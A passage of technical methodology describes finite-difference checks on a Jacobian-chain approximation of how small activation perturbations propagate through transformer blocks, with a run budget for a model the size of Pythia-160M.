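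One way to check the result is to halve ε, which should roughly halve the relative error. If the error rises as ε shrinks, rounding is the likely cause. Adding the differences for εv and −εv cancels the linear response, so half the sum gives the second-order part of the error. If this part is small compared with the total error, the recurrence with a constant M describes the model poorly. Another check is to compare the error with that of a simpler prediction, that εv passes through all the blocks unchanged, since a chain of Jacobians that does no better is not worth computing.

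The same runs can measure the error from using a Jacobian computed on another prompt or averaged over many prompts. As ε shrinks, the error should stop falling at some value, which is the part caused by using the wrong matrix.

With 20 prompts, 10 directions, 8 sizes and both signs, the test takes 3,200 perturbed runs for each starting block, which is a small job for a model the size of Pythia-160M. Using several starting blocks would separate the effect of the number of blocks from the effect of their position, since eight early blocks may be much harder to approximate than eight late ones.
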